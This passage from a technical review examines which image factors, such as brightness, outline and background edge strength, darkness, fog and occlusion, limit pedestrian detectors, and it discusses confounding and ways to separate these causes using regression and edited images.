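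Smajić trusts the KI-A result more because it comes from over 145,000 test images, while the 500 images from CityPersons are prone to noise and outliers. The concern about CityPersons is fair. If its test images contained 20 very bright people and the true recall for them was 0.80, the measured recall would have a 95% margin of roughly ±0.18. With only five such people, the margin would be about ±0.35. That much noise could hide a drop like the one on KI-A. The thesis doesn't report the number of very bright people or error margins for the curves, so the flat line for CityPersons is weak evidence that brightness doesn't harm detection in real images.

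The large number of KI-A images is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulation places the same figures in many scenes. About 70% of the pedestrians in the test set were figures that had also appeared in the training data. If only a few figures wear all white, thousands of test images could still show only a few different bright pedestrians. The drop might then reflect something else about those figures, such as their clothing or posture.

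It is also unclear whether the curve is based on the brightness of the body alone, which is the thesis's definition of foreground brightness, or of the whole box, which is the paper's. Smajić credits Bayzidi with designing the graphs for the paper, so the curve may be the same in both texts. If the curve is based on the whole box, pale backgrounds could explain some of the drop.

The KI-A results for weather and time of day don't establish whether strong light is the cause. F1 was lowest under a clear sky and about 5% higher under a partly clouded one. Clear skies were common in the training images, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the difference. Direct sun makes some people very bright, which would fit the drop in recall, but it also causes deep shadows and glare. Smajić suspects that some other factor varies with the type of sky. F1 was highest in daytime and about 10%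 lower when the sun was near the horizon and the images were darker and more orange.

Even a real drop in recall for very bright pedestrians would hardly affect overall recall. If 1% of pedestrians were that bright and the detector found 59% of them instead of 89%, overall recall would fall by only 0.003.

### Results for smooth backgrounds and weak outlines

When background edge strength was between 0 and 0.1, recall fell on both datasets. The drop was larger on CityPersons, where recall was more than 30% below its usual level. Smajić notes that training examples were plentiful in this range, so a shortage of smooth backgrounds doesn't explain the drop.

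Recall also fell against very busy backgrounds. On KI-A it dropped sharply above a value of 0.3, while on CityPersons it stayed stable for longer and collapsed at 0.63. Recall would follow this kind of curve if clutter distracted the detector and smooth backgrounds came with some other difficulty. However, most training examples have low values, so a shortage of busy backgrounds in training could also explain the decline at high values.

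Boundary edge strength had a larger effect. Smajić reports a 50% drop on both datasets between strengths of 0 and 0.1, again a range with many training examples. This supports the explanation that detectors miss people whose outlines blend into the background.

The figure of 50% can't apply to a large share of pedestrians, though. Mask R-CNN found 89.4% of the relevant people in the KI-A test set. If its recall between 0 and 0.1 had averaged half that, or 44.7%, those people could make up at most 19% of the total, even if it had found everyone else:

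(1 − 0.894) / (1 − 0.447) = 0.19

If the range holds a larger share of the test pedestrians, the 50% must apply only to those closest to zero. The histogram would then need much narrower bars to show whether training covered the weakest outlines well. The same caution applies to background edge strength, where the thesis also treats 0 to 0.1 as a single range.

On KI-A, recall declined as boundary edge strength rose above 0.3, contrary to what Smajić had expected. CityPersons had too few examples and too many outliers for him to identify a trend there. He calls for further experiments before anyone draws conclusions about high edge strengths.

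One possible reason is that the two edge measures overlap. The band around a person includes some background pixels, and a sharp, well-lit image raises edge strength both at the outline and behind the person. People with very strong outlines may therefore often stand in front of busy scenery, which would explain why both curves decline above 0.3 on KI-A. A dark or blurred image lowers both measures, so the two drops near zero may partly reflect the same missed pedestrians. The thesis plots recall against one factor at a time, without holding the other edge measure, fog or occlusion constant.

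With the values Smajić had already stored, it would be fairly simple to compare recall for smooth and textured backgrounds among pedestrians with similar boundary edge strength. If the drop in recall disappeared, the weak outline would be the better explanation. If it remained, the background would matter in some other way, perhaps because a blank wall gives the network little context.

Edge strength over the whole image mattered less. On KI-A, F1 fell by more than 10% when it was below 0.2, and on CityPersons the curve was unstable in that range. Smajić suggests using whole-image edge strength to flag images where the detector is likely to perform worse, since software can compute it from the image alone. Boundary edge strength could not be used this way, because computing it requires the outline of a person the detector may have missed.

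### Results for contrast, entropy and whole-image brightness

The researchers rejected whole-image brightness, contrast and contrast to background as factors that limit performance. Performance rose slightly with image brightness, but Smajić considered the training data too unevenly distributed to support a conclusion. He saw no clear effect of contrast except at high values, where training examples were very scarce. Contrast to background had no visible effect, and most of its values were close to zero.

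Contrast to background was zero for both walls in the earlier example, so rejecting that measure doesn't rule out an effect from the difference in tone between a person and the background. Boundary edge strength comes closer to measuring that difference, and it had one of the largest effects in the study.

Recall was much more strongly related to the entropy of the person's box. It rose with entropy on both datasets, and on KI-A it fell to zero at the lowest values. Smajić admits there were too few training examples at that extreme but accepts the factor because of the trend over the rest of the range. Low entropy can have several causes, including fog, darkness and a plain coat against a plain wall, so the curve doesn't show why recall fell.

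The heaviest fog lowered performance on KI-A by more than 50%, and recall on KI-A collapsed once more than 90% of a person was hidden. F1 was almost 10% lower on wet roads. Networks that also predict masks or joints showed no consistent advantage.

The thesis rates the severity of each effect. The table shows the ratings for the measures based on grey values and for the simulation's records of light, and the verdicts in the two texts. A dash means CityPersons has no data for the factor.

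| Factor | Severity, KI-A | Severity, CityPersons | Accepted in paper | Accepted in thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary edge strength | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy | High | High | No | Yes |
| Background edge strength | Medium | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Edge strength, whole image | Low | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Foreground brightness | Low | None | No | Yes |
| Time of day | Low | – | No | Yes |
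| Type of sky | Low | – | No | Yes |
| Brightness, whole image | None | None | No | No |
| Contrast | None | None | No | No |
| Contrast to background | None | None | No | No |
| Lens flare | None | – | No | No |
| Vignetting (darker image borders) | None | – | No | No |

Smajić doesn't state how large a drop each rating requires, and he can't have based the ratings only on the size of the largest drop. He rates crowdedness "Medium" on KI-A for a drop of more than 30%, but foreground brightness "Low" for a drop also described as more than 30%. He may have considered how few people are that bright. In that case, "Low" would mean that brightness has little effect on overall performance, even though a very bright person would still be at considerable risk of being missed.

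### Why the paper and the thesis disagree about brightness

Bayzidi and colleagues accept nine factors: occlusion, distance, boundary edge strength, background edge strength, box height, crowdedness, whole-image edge strength, fog and wetness. Their conference poster lists the same nine. Smajić accepts sixteen factors: these nine plus entropy, the box's aspect ratio, the number of visible pixels, truncation at the image border, type of sky, time of day and foreground brightness.

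The paper says little about why its list omits foreground brightness. It notes that the correlation coefficients for this factor differ considerably between the two datasets, and its graphs of individual factors cover only six others. Still, the omission follows from the paper's definition, which excludes a factor if performance declines along with the frequency of training examples. Foreground brightness fits that pattern on KI-A, because recall falls at the bright end, where training examples are also rare.

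Bayzidi and colleagues advise against dismissing the factors they left out until someone has added training images with the rare values and measured performance again. Their study is best understood as leaving open whether foreground brightness harms detection.

Smajić accepts foreground brightness as a limiting factor because the KI-A test set is large. A large test set can show that a drop in recall is real, but his definition also depends on whether poor coverage in the training set caused the drop. Measuring recall on a million bright pedestrians would not show that if the network had trained on only a handful.

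He does apply the training-data condition to other factors. He dismisses the rise in performance with whole-image brightness because of how the training data is distributed, and he disregards the effect of high contrast because so few training images have it. Images with lens flare performed worse at three of the four intensities in his graph, but he rejects lens flare as a factor because the data covers it too poorly. By the same standard, he should have left foreground brightness undecided.

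Like foreground brightness, the box's aspect ratio and the type of sky are exceptions. Smajić accepts aspect ratio even though he suggests that its main problem is a shortage of unusual shapes in the training data, which is the explanation his definition is meant to exclude. He accepts the type of sky although he thinks another factor may explain its effect. His sixteen factors therefore include some that meet the definition and others that he considered important for different reasons.

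The paper's list also includes some doubtful factors. One is whole-image edge strength. Its values on KI-A follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the low values where F1 fell may have been rare in training. Another is crowdedness, which according to the thesis has no clear effect on CityPersons and reaches high values only in KI-A.

Background edge strength is a stronger candidate for a limiting factor than foreground brightness under either definition. Detection drops at low edge strength on both datasets, in a range with many training examples. The smooth background itself may not cause the misses, however, because the definition rules out poor training coverage but not darkness, blur or a partly hidden body. The drop at high edge strength doesn't meet the definition, because busy backgrounds were rare in training.

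### Detector age and later work

The detectors were already several years old in 2022: Faster R-CNN (2015), SSD (2016), Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet (2017), and FCOS (2019). Their exact recall values are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The shapes of the curves may still apply, because a newer network could find more people overall and still miss those with weak outlines more often than others.

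A detector's age alone doesn't predict how well it works in poor light. *AegisBench* (2026) tested Faster R-CNN and two other architectures on finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Under strong simulated darkness, all three found nobody. Under milder darkness, Faster R-CNN held up best wherever any of them still found people. Average precision, which covers many confidence thresholds, also collapsed, so a badly chosen threshold had not caused the failure. The Volkswagen curves use only one threshold per network, so they can't show whether a missed bright person's box scored just below the threshold or the network proposed no box.

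*Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) applies similar methods to birds, relating recall to brightness, RMS contrast and background edges. It measures brightness and contrast both over the whole frame and inside the bird's box, so it does not rely on a whole-image average to describe one small object. It measures background clutter as the share of pixels anywhere outside the birds' boxes that an edge detector marks as edges. The Volkswagen measure instead averages the strength of edges close to the person, so similar curves in the two studies would not necessarily mean the same thing.

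Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) focus more directly on driving in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*. They relate properties of pedestrians and their surroundings to the errors of detectors that locate people in three dimensions using either a camera or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Besides examining factors one at a time, they train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the errors. This model can account for several factors together, unlike the Volkswagen curves.

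None of these three studies repeats the Volkswagen experiment on a 2025 or 2026 pedestrian detector. A repetition would need both a newer network and a way to distinguish people who are hard to see from people who were poorly represented in the training data, a problem on which the paper and the thesis differ.

In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau (2022) trained a separate classifier to recognise pedestrians using only factors such as occlusion and contrast. If the classifier indicates that a person should be detectable but the detector misses them, the likely cause is a bias in the detector's training data. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, another set of real street images, they found biases related to pose, ethnicity and location. Hagn reports in his dissertation that the visual factors also strongly influence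 whether a detector finds a pedestrian.

Applying this method to the very bright pedestrians in KI-A could help decide whether to leave brightness out, as the paper does, or include it, as the thesis does. If the classifier rated most of the missed people as easy to detect, that would point to a gap in the training data and support leaving brightness out. If it rated most of them as hard to detect, the case for including brightness would be stronger.

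## Other measurements on real driving images: contrast, darkness and confounding factors

The Volkswagen curves relate recall to one property at a time, so something else could be causing the drops in recall for smooth backgrounds and weak outlines. Other researchers have measured how size, blur, contrast and darkness relate to missed pedestrians in real street images. Several of the relationships they found shrink or reverse when another property is included in the comparison.

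### Small, blurred and badly exposed people

Before deep networks took over the field, *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) examined the mistakes of Checkerboards, then the best detector on the Caltech-USA benchmark. Checkerboards filters colour values and histograms of edge directions, then passes the results to a collection of decision trees, without using a deep network. The Caltech images come from a car driving through Los Angeles, and the test set has 4,024 of them.

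The researchers set the threshold to give one false alarm per ten images and sorted the errors by hand. People who appeared small in the image and people who were partly hidden were common among the 148 misses. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced another large collection of street images, mentions an earlier comparison of 16 detectors on Caltech that found the same two difficulties.

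Zhang and colleagues noticed that small people were often also blurred, overexposed or underexposed. A detector would therefore miss blurred people more often even if only size mattered. To separate these effects, they measured the size, blur and contrast of each detection and compared these with its confidence score. Neither low contrast nor blur correlated with low scores, so they concluded that small people are hard to detect because they cover few pixels.

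This result may not apply to deep networks. Engineers usually divide edge histograms by the nearby edge strength, which cancels much of the local difference in contrast, while a deep network has to learn such a correction. The comparison also covers only boxes that Checkerboards produced, so it leaves out people too faint for the detector to propose a box.

### Darkness

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) report results for eight deep detectors in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, an earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They mainly studied fairness between groups of people, and split the results by light to see whether the gaps widened at night. The 8,311 images come from CityPersons (1,525, all by day), EuroCity Persons (2,427 by day and 2,126 at night) and BDD100k, a set of American driving images (2,233, day and night). Dawn and dusk count as day in BDD100k.

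Four of the eight detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The researchers ran published, pre-trained versions of them all. The table shows the share of adults each detector missed.

| Detector | Type | Day | Night | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 4.52% | 6.81% | 2.29 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 4.50% | 7.34% | 2.84 |
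| RetinaNet | General | 12.73% | 18.97% | 6.24 |
| YOLOX | General | 10.80% | 17.81% | 7.01 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 27.87% | 49.72% | 21.85 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 28.64% | 63.42% | 34.78 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 34.80% | 72.60% | 37.80 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 26.52% | 65.10% | 38.58 |
| Average | | 18.80% | 37.72% | 18.92 |

The average miss rate of the eight detectors doubles at night, but this average doesn't represent any of them well. The miss rate rises by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the general detectors and 33.3 for the pedestrian detectors, which account for nearly nine tenths of the overall increase. The difference between the groups is less extreme in relative terms. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, misses 1.6 times as many adults at night as by day, and ALFNet, a pedestrian detector, misses 2.5 times as many.

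Even the small increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The daytime, night-time and overall rates imply a sample of about 14,400 adults by day and 5,100 at night. At those sample sizes, the 95% margin of error for Faster R-CNN is roughly 0.3 percentage points by day and 0.7 at night, though people in the same image are not fully independent cases.

### What the detectors had learned from

Li and colleagues do not list the training data of the eight networks. Three of them, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, may have been trained on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. The versions in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* were trained on it, and both studies used published weights, though not necessarily the same ones. The four general detectors come from MMDetection, a toolkit whose standard models are trained on COCO, a varied collection of everyday photographs.

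At least three of the four detectors that did much worse at night were therefore probably trained on few or no images of streets at night. If so, they also had an advantage by day, because about a third of the daytime adults appear in CityPersons images, which came from the same cameras as their training data. Their drop in performance at night would then reflect both darkness and unfamiliar images.

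Comparing day and night within BDD100k removes part of this advantage. Li and colleagues had skin-tone labels only for that dataset, so their skin-tone results allow this comparison. With the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups combined, Faster R-CNN missed 4.9% of pedestrians by day and 7.9% at night, while ALFNet missed 37.4% by day and 73.6% at night. The increase in misses at night is nearly the same size as before, so switching datasets did not cause it. However, BDD100k's night images may still differ from its day images in streets, distances and crowds.

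The two types of detector differ in network size as well as training data. Three of the general detectors use a 101-layer network to extract features from the image, while ALFNet, CSP and PRNet use a 50-layer network. A larger network might cope better with darkness regardless of its training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same network with and without night images.

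The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ALFNet missed 34.1% of people at a threshold of 0.25 and 60.6% at 0.75, while the miss rate of the Cascade R-CNN tested there rose only from 5.6% to 10.8%. If darkness lowers every score slightly, a detector like ALFNet loses many people whose boxes scored just above the threshold. A lower threshold could then recover some of the detections it loses at night, but would cause more false alarms.

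### Three levels of contrast

Li and colleagues divided the range of RMS contrast over the whole image into three equal intervals, with 1,163 images at low contrast, 3,933 at medium and 837 at high. They found no consistent pattern in overall performance. The average miss rate for adults was 26.04% at low contrast, 23.13% at medium and 23.53% at high.

The two types of detector again differ in ways the overall average doesn't show. All four general detectors miss fewer adults at each higher contrast level, and their average miss rate falls from 12.5% to 6.1%. The pedestrian detectors share no common trend, and MGAN gets steadily worse as contrast rises. The table lists these figures beside those for light-skinned pedestrians, who all come from BDD100k.

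| Detector | All adults: low | Medium | High | BDD100k, light-skinned: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 18.23% | 12.05% | 6.91% | 2.52% | 5.75% | 4.15% |
| RetinaNet | 18.70% | 13.85% | 10.28% | 10.08% | 8.60% | 7.27% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.56% | 5.08% | 4.00% | 6.72% | 6.16% | 5.04% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.48% | 5.05% | 3.33% | 5.04% | 5.64% | 4.01% |
| ALFNet | 42.24% | 35.42% | 34.26% | 72.27% | 42.62% | 37.09% |
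| CSP | 38.72% | 36.92% | 40.72% | 90.76% | 62.40% | 53.26% |
| MGAN | 30.68% | 33.20% | 40.38% | 84.03% | 52.30% | 49.26% |
| PRNet | 46.67% | 43.46% | 48.33% | 86.55% | 59.92% | 54.15% |

MGAN's miss rate rises with contrast when the datasets are pooled but falls with contrast in BDD100k alone. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, probably occurs because the mix of datasets differs between contrast levels. Judging by the percentages, only 5% of the BDD100k people with a skin-tone label were in low-contrast images, and 27% were in high-contrast ones. Across all datasets, 20% of images had low contrast and 14% had high contrast. BDD100k is therefore overrepresented in the high-contrast group, and MGAN performs badly on it at any contrast.

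The trend within BDD100k doesn't isolate the effect of contrast either, because most of the low-contrast images may be night images. CSP missed 90.76% of light-skinned people at low contrast and 92.21% at night, and the two rates are similarly close for ALFNet, MGAN and PRNet. The general detectors, whose performance drops less at night, show only a small and uneven trend with contrast. The low-contrast group also has only 119 light-skinned people.

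These data therefore do not settle whether whole-image contrast affects detection, and they have little bearing on whether a person stands out from the wall behind them.

Skin tone made almost no difference, with an average gap of 0.44 points. This result is weak evidence about foreground brightness because clothing covers most of a pedestrian's body.

### Ranking many influences at once

*Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) ranked 22 properties by their effect on the recall of three detectors, so the effect of light can be compared with that of, say, distance. It used nuScenes, a set of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, and included vehicles and animals as well as pedestrians. The size of the object's box had the largest effect, with recall rising from zero for the smallest boxes to almost 90%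 for larger ones. Recall also differed by about 20% depending on which way the object faced.

Kuznietsov and colleagues extended this approach to detecting pedestrians in three dimensions. They tested three camera and three LiDAR detectors on the nuScenes validation data, and counted a person as found if the predicted position was within two metres of the true one. Recall was 0.52 to 0.57 for the camera detectors and 0.63 to 0.85 for the LiDAR detectors.

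One of their measures is Kendall's tau, which compares pedestrians in pairs. A pair agrees if the person with the higher value, such as the greater distance, is the one the detector found, and disagrees if that person is the one it missed. Leaving out the correction for ties:

Kendall's tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A value near −1 for distance would mean that detectors almost always miss the farther person. Tau can't register a relationship that rises and then falls. The researchers therefore added mutual information, which measures how much knowing the property reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

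Mutual information = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here x is the value of the property and y is "found" or "missed". Suppose half of the people are in front of moderately textured backgrounds, a quarter in front of very smooth ones and a quarter in front of very busy ones. If recall is 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the other two, tau is zero, but mutual information is about 0.15 bits. Mutual information would therefore detect a curve like the Volkswagen one for background edges, where recall falls at both ends, though it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

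Both measures still consider one property at a time, whereas the random forest that Kuznietsov and colleagues trained considers them together. To rank the properties in that model, they calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the properties. A property's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that property is added, over all the orders in which the properties could be added.

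For the camera detectors, all three methods ranked distance, apparent size and occlusion as the most influential factors. Time of day and weather had little influence. LiDAR detectors depended more on whether the person was moving, and more often missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down.

The low rank of time of day seems to conflict with the large night losses of ALFNet and CSP. One possible reason is that nuScenes includes night recordings, so detectors trained on it have seen darkness. The ranking method also favours common conditions, because it averages the size of the Shapley values over all pedestrians. In a simple additive model, a condition that affects a share p of people and lowers their chance of detection by d has an average absolute value of:

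2 × p × (1 − p) × d

If darkness affects 10% of pedestrians and lowers their chance of being detected by 0.2, its value is 0.036. If being beyond a certain distance lowers the chance by the same amount for half of pedestrians, its value is 0.1. Darkness therefore ranks much lower, even though it is just as harmful to each pedestrian it affects.

The data also cover little bad weather. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, while haze usually means less than 4 kilometres and fog less than 0.5. The validation set has only 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and the weather values come from the nearest weather station and stay constant within each scene. The properties don't include brightness, contrast or edge strength measured from pixels, so the ranking can't show whether outlines and backgrounds matter. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that the random forest's explanations are not necessarily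 causal, because models with similar accuracy can rely on different properties.

### How fog could imitate a background effect

Fog weakens both the texture of a wall and the outline of a person in front of it. It can therefore act as a confounder, a third property that changes both the measured factor, here background texture, and the detection rate. A confounder can produce a difference in recall between smooth and textured backgrounds even if the background has no effect.

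Suppose a detector finds 90% of people in clear air and 45% in fog, whatever is behind them. Half of the people with smooth backgrounds are in fog, but only 5% of the others are. Recall for the two groups is then:

Smooth backgrounds: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.675

Other backgrounds: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.878

A plot of recall against background edge strength would show a drop of 20 percentage points for the smoothest backgrounds. Collecting more images of blank walls, as an engineer might do in response, would not help.

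Fog could explain part of the drop for people with smooth backgrounds on KI-A, where the simulation adds fog and heavy fog more than halved performance. It is a poor explanation for the drop on CityPersons, because Li and colleagues report that their datasets, including CityPersons, rarely contain fog. With a usual recall of about 0.80, the drop of more than 30% would put recall at 0.56 or lower. If fog halved recall to 0.40, at least 60% of the people with smooth backgrounds would have to be in fog to produce that drop, which is more than a dataset with almost no fog could contain.

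### Car doors that count as background

Occlusion is a more plausible confounder on CityPersons, because Smajić's measure counts a smooth car door in front of someone's legs as background.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared miss rates for people with visible and hidden joints, using 194,909 annotated pedestrians from European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden. The increase was 12.2 points for upper-body joints and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. According to the study, a typical case of hidden legs is a person behind a vehicle or another low, wide obstacle.

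These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop on CityPersons hidden legs could explain. Suppose recall is 0.90 for people with visible legs and 0.69 for people with hidden legs. If 60% of people with smooth "backgrounds" have hidden legs, compared with 20% of the others, recall is 0.77 for the smooth group and 0.86 for the others. That gap of about 8 points is much smaller than the drop. Even if everyone in the smooth group had hidden legs and nobody else did, the gap would be only 21 points.

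However, the average may understate how large the effect of occlusion can be. For a hidden knee, the increase ranged from about 7 points for Cascade R-CNN to 34 for a large version of YOLOv12. A door that hides most of the body would have a larger effect than one that hides only the knees. Occlusion could therefore explain much of the drop if the smoothest boxes mostly belong to heavily hidden people, but little of it otherwise.

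Existing annotations could help decide this. CityPersons uses images from Cityscapes, and Feifel and colleagues used the Cityscapes pixel labels to separate visible people from occluded ones. The same labels would show whether the smooth area in a pedestrian's box is road, building or car. A researcher could leave out the boxes that contain car pixels and plot the curve again.

### Stratification, matching and regression

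Leaving out those boxes is a simple form of stratification, which means comparing like with like inside groups that share the confounder. In the fog example, recall in clear air is 0.90 for both kinds of background, and in fog it is 0.45 for both, so the apparent effect disappears. To get one figure for each background, a researcher weights the groups by the same shares:

Adjusted recall = Σ (share of all people in the group × recall in the group)

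*Beyond Overall Accuracy* checked the influence of size by repeating its comparisons with only people taller than 110 pixels. The differences between poses kept the same direction and nearly the same magnitude. Li and colleagues split their data by light to compare groups of people within day and within night, but they did not compare day with night among people of similar size.

The method needs a lot of data because five properties with three levels each produce 243 groups. Smajić tested his detectors on the 500 CityPersons validation images, which would leave many of these groups empty.

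Matching compares similar pedestrians directly instead of sorting them into fixed groups. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an algorithm that takes two slices of a dataset with different performance and pairs pedestrians from one with the most similar pedestrians in the other. The researcher selects the properties used to judge similarity, such as distance from the vehicle. If the difference in performance persists among the pairs, the property that defines the slice is a more credible cause. To test the effect of smooth backgrounds, each pair might contain two people at the same distance with the same share of the body visible, one in front of a blank wall and the other in front of a shop window.

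Some pedestrians will have no good match. For example, if nearly everyone in front of a very smooth background is half hidden, few fully visible pedestrians remain to compare, and the result applies only to them.

Regression uses all the cases but has to assume a formula for how the properties combine. Logistic regression, a common choice, predicts the logarithm of the odds of detection:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × smooth + b₂ × fog

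Here p is the probability that the detector finds the person, and "smooth" and "fog" are each 1 or 0. Fitting the equation to the fog example gives b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −2.40, which is correct because fog causes the whole loss in that example.

*Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* applied this method to 529 birds from four recording sessions. Considered alone, background clutter seemed to have a large effect on the detector RT-DETR, which found 76.7% of birds in the most cluttered images, 22.8 points fewer than in its best group. In a regression that also included size, brightness, contrast, blur, crowding and recording session, the coefficient for clutter was practically zero (−0.01). For a version of YOLO-World trained on the birds and tested on the same images, it was −1.02. Confounding could therefore explain the apparent effect of clutter on RT-DETR but not on YOLO-World.

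The regression estimates are also fragile. RT-DETR missed only about 51 birds, which is little data for estimating so many coefficients. Its brightness coefficient was −2.95, meaning that brighter birds or images went with more misses, yet in the simple comparison it missed dark birds most often. Brightness, contrast and session probably overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects reliably.

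Ponn and colleagues dealt with overlap by removing properties that a model could predict from the others, which reduced their list from 22 to 15. For example, they dropped the label for night because it duplicated the time of day. This makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, but each score may include the effect of a removed property.

A researcher also has to decide which properties not to adjust for. If a pale wall causes misses by weakening a pale person's outline, boundary edge strength is a step in that process, not a confounder, and holding it constant would remove the effect under study. Similarly, holding contrast constant would understate the harm done by darkness, because part of that harm comes from reduced contrast.

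All three remedies depend on what the dataset records. Pairing pedestrians by distance and occlusion does not control for glare, dirt on the windscreen or coat colour unless the dataset includes labels for these too. Changing only the background in a single image would keep all of them the same.

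## Experiments that change the images or the training data

If a detector finds someone in an original image but misses them in an edited copy, the edit caused the miss, because nothing else in the scene changed. Changing the training images tests whether a detector misses people in the dark because it was trained on too few images of them. If the misses disappear after engineers add night scenes, the shortage of those images caused them.

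### Why an edited image isolates a cause

In a brightness test, the researcher makes several copies of a set of annotated images, each a step darker or lighter than the last. The researcher then runs the same detector on every copy and compares the results for each pedestrian.

This comparison also needs fewer people than a comparison of separate groups. Suppose a detector finds 850 of 1,000 pedestrians in the original images and 800 in the darker copies. If these were two different groups of people, the drop of 5 percentage points in recall would have a 95% margin of about ±3.3 points. With edited copies, the researcher can count the individual changes, for example 70 people lost (L) and 20 gained (G) among n pedestrians:

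Change in recall = (G − L) / n

Standard error = √[L + G − (L − G)² / n] / n

The margin then shrinks to about ±1.8 points.

Even so, most edits change brightness and edges together. The table applies three common edits to a pale person (grey value 200) and a dark person (60). The last edit, gamma compression, follows a curve:

New value = 255 × (old value / 255)^γ

The last three columns give the difference in grey value at the person's outline.

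| Edit | Brightness of the pale person | Pale person, wall of 190 | Pale person, wall of 60 | Dark person, wall of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 10 | 140 | 10 |
| Add 60 to every pixel | 1.00 | 5 | 135 | 10 |
| Halve every pixel | 0.39 | 5 | 70 | 5 |
| Gamma compression, γ = 2.8 | 0.51 | 17 | 125 | 2 |

Adding a constant to every pixel brightens the image without changing the outlines, until pixels clip at 255. Halving every pixel value halves the contrast of every outline. A gamma curve that darkens the whole image strengthens the faint outline of a pale person against a pale background, but almost erases that of a dark person against a dark background. Two tests meant to simulate dusk can therefore lead to opposite predictions about the same pedestrian.

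Real dusk differs from all three edits. Every pixel collects fewer electrons, and the camera responds with a longer exposure or a higher gain. Either change restores much of the brightness but adds motion blur or noise.

### Brightness tests from 2018 to 2026

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on pedestrians in *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance*, using five high-quality surveillance videos of a campus, a town centre and a car park. They made 52 degraded versions of each video by compressing it, lowering its resolution, adding noise or changing its brightness. Four of the ten brightness levels were darker than the original and six were brighter. They tested seven detectors, none of which was a deep network.

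They defined accuracy (A) as one minus the log-average miss rate and measured how well it held up across the damaged versions:

Stability = 1 − √{mean of [0.8 × D + 0.2 × R]}

D is the squared relative change in accuracy from the original video, capped at 1. R penalises a detector whose accuracy rises again as the video gets worse, because that makes it hard to predict. If accuracy were half its original value at every level, D would be 0.25, R would be 0, and stability would be 0.55.

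Changes in brightness harmed the detectors less than the other three kinds of damage, but that ranking depends on how severe each kind was. The lowest resolution, for example, shrank an entire campus scene to 24 by 18 pixels, too small for any detector to be expected to find people.

Detectors that relied only on histograms of edge directions coped best with changes in brightness, while two that also used colour and lightness values were more sensitive. This suggests that brightness matters less to a detector that responds to relative differences in grey value. Fang and colleagues also concluded that overexposed video was harder than dark video. This fits the effect of clipping, which can erase the difference between a person and the background, while darkening usually preserves some of it.

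In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer networks, but with potholes and speed bumps instead of people. They trained four detectors on normal images and tested them on copies darkened by gamma compression, with added noise. They measured mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (mAP@50), given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

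All four detectors kept about 97% of their original score at simulated dusk, which lowered the images' mean brightness from 0.46 to 0.33. They kept 64% to 70% at simulated night (mean brightness 0.21) and 28% to 37% at the most severe level (0.14). Detection of people fell similarly steeply on the aerial benchmark AegisBench.

In the pothole test, the noise grew with each step and the most severe level also included motion blur, so darkness alone may not have caused the fall. Potholes are flat patches on the road, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many pedestrians a detector would miss.

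The result also depended on how the researchers darkened the images. Before settling on gamma compression, Eje and colleagues tried shifting the brightness of every pixel by a constant. With that method, the score of YOLOv8n, one of the four detectors, fell from 0.88 to 0.056 at dusk, whereas gamma compression with noise left it at 0.855. They attribute the drop to the shifted images looking unrealistic. The two methods may not have been applied equally strongly, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any brightness test that uses only one method of darkening.

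### Editing only the person or only the background

Both of these tests change the whole image, so they can't show whether a detector misses a bright pedestrian because of the brightness or because of a weak outline. To separate the two, a researcher would change the person and the background independently and test all the combinations. Suppose recall came out as follows:

| | Pale wall | Dark wall |
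|---|---|---|
| Pale person | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Dark person | 0.90 | 0.62 |

If average recall were 0.74 for pale people and 0.76 for dark people, a person's brightness by itself would hardly matter. If recall were also 28 percentage points lower, on average, when the tones of the person and the wall matched, that would suggest the weak outline was the cause.

To test whether smooth backgrounds themselves lower recall, the researcher would replace a brick wall with a uniform one of the same mean grey value. This would remove the texture but leave the pedestrian's outline about as strong on average. If recall fell, smoothness itself would be lowering it. If recall stayed the same or rose, the low recall that Smajić found against smooth backgrounds would have to come from something else that occurs with them.

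Replacing the background behind a person can create false outlines. If the mask is one pixel too wide, a thin rim of the old background stays around the person, in the area where the detector relies on edges. A sensible control is to cut the person out and paste them back in front of their original background, so that any change in recall comes from the editing.

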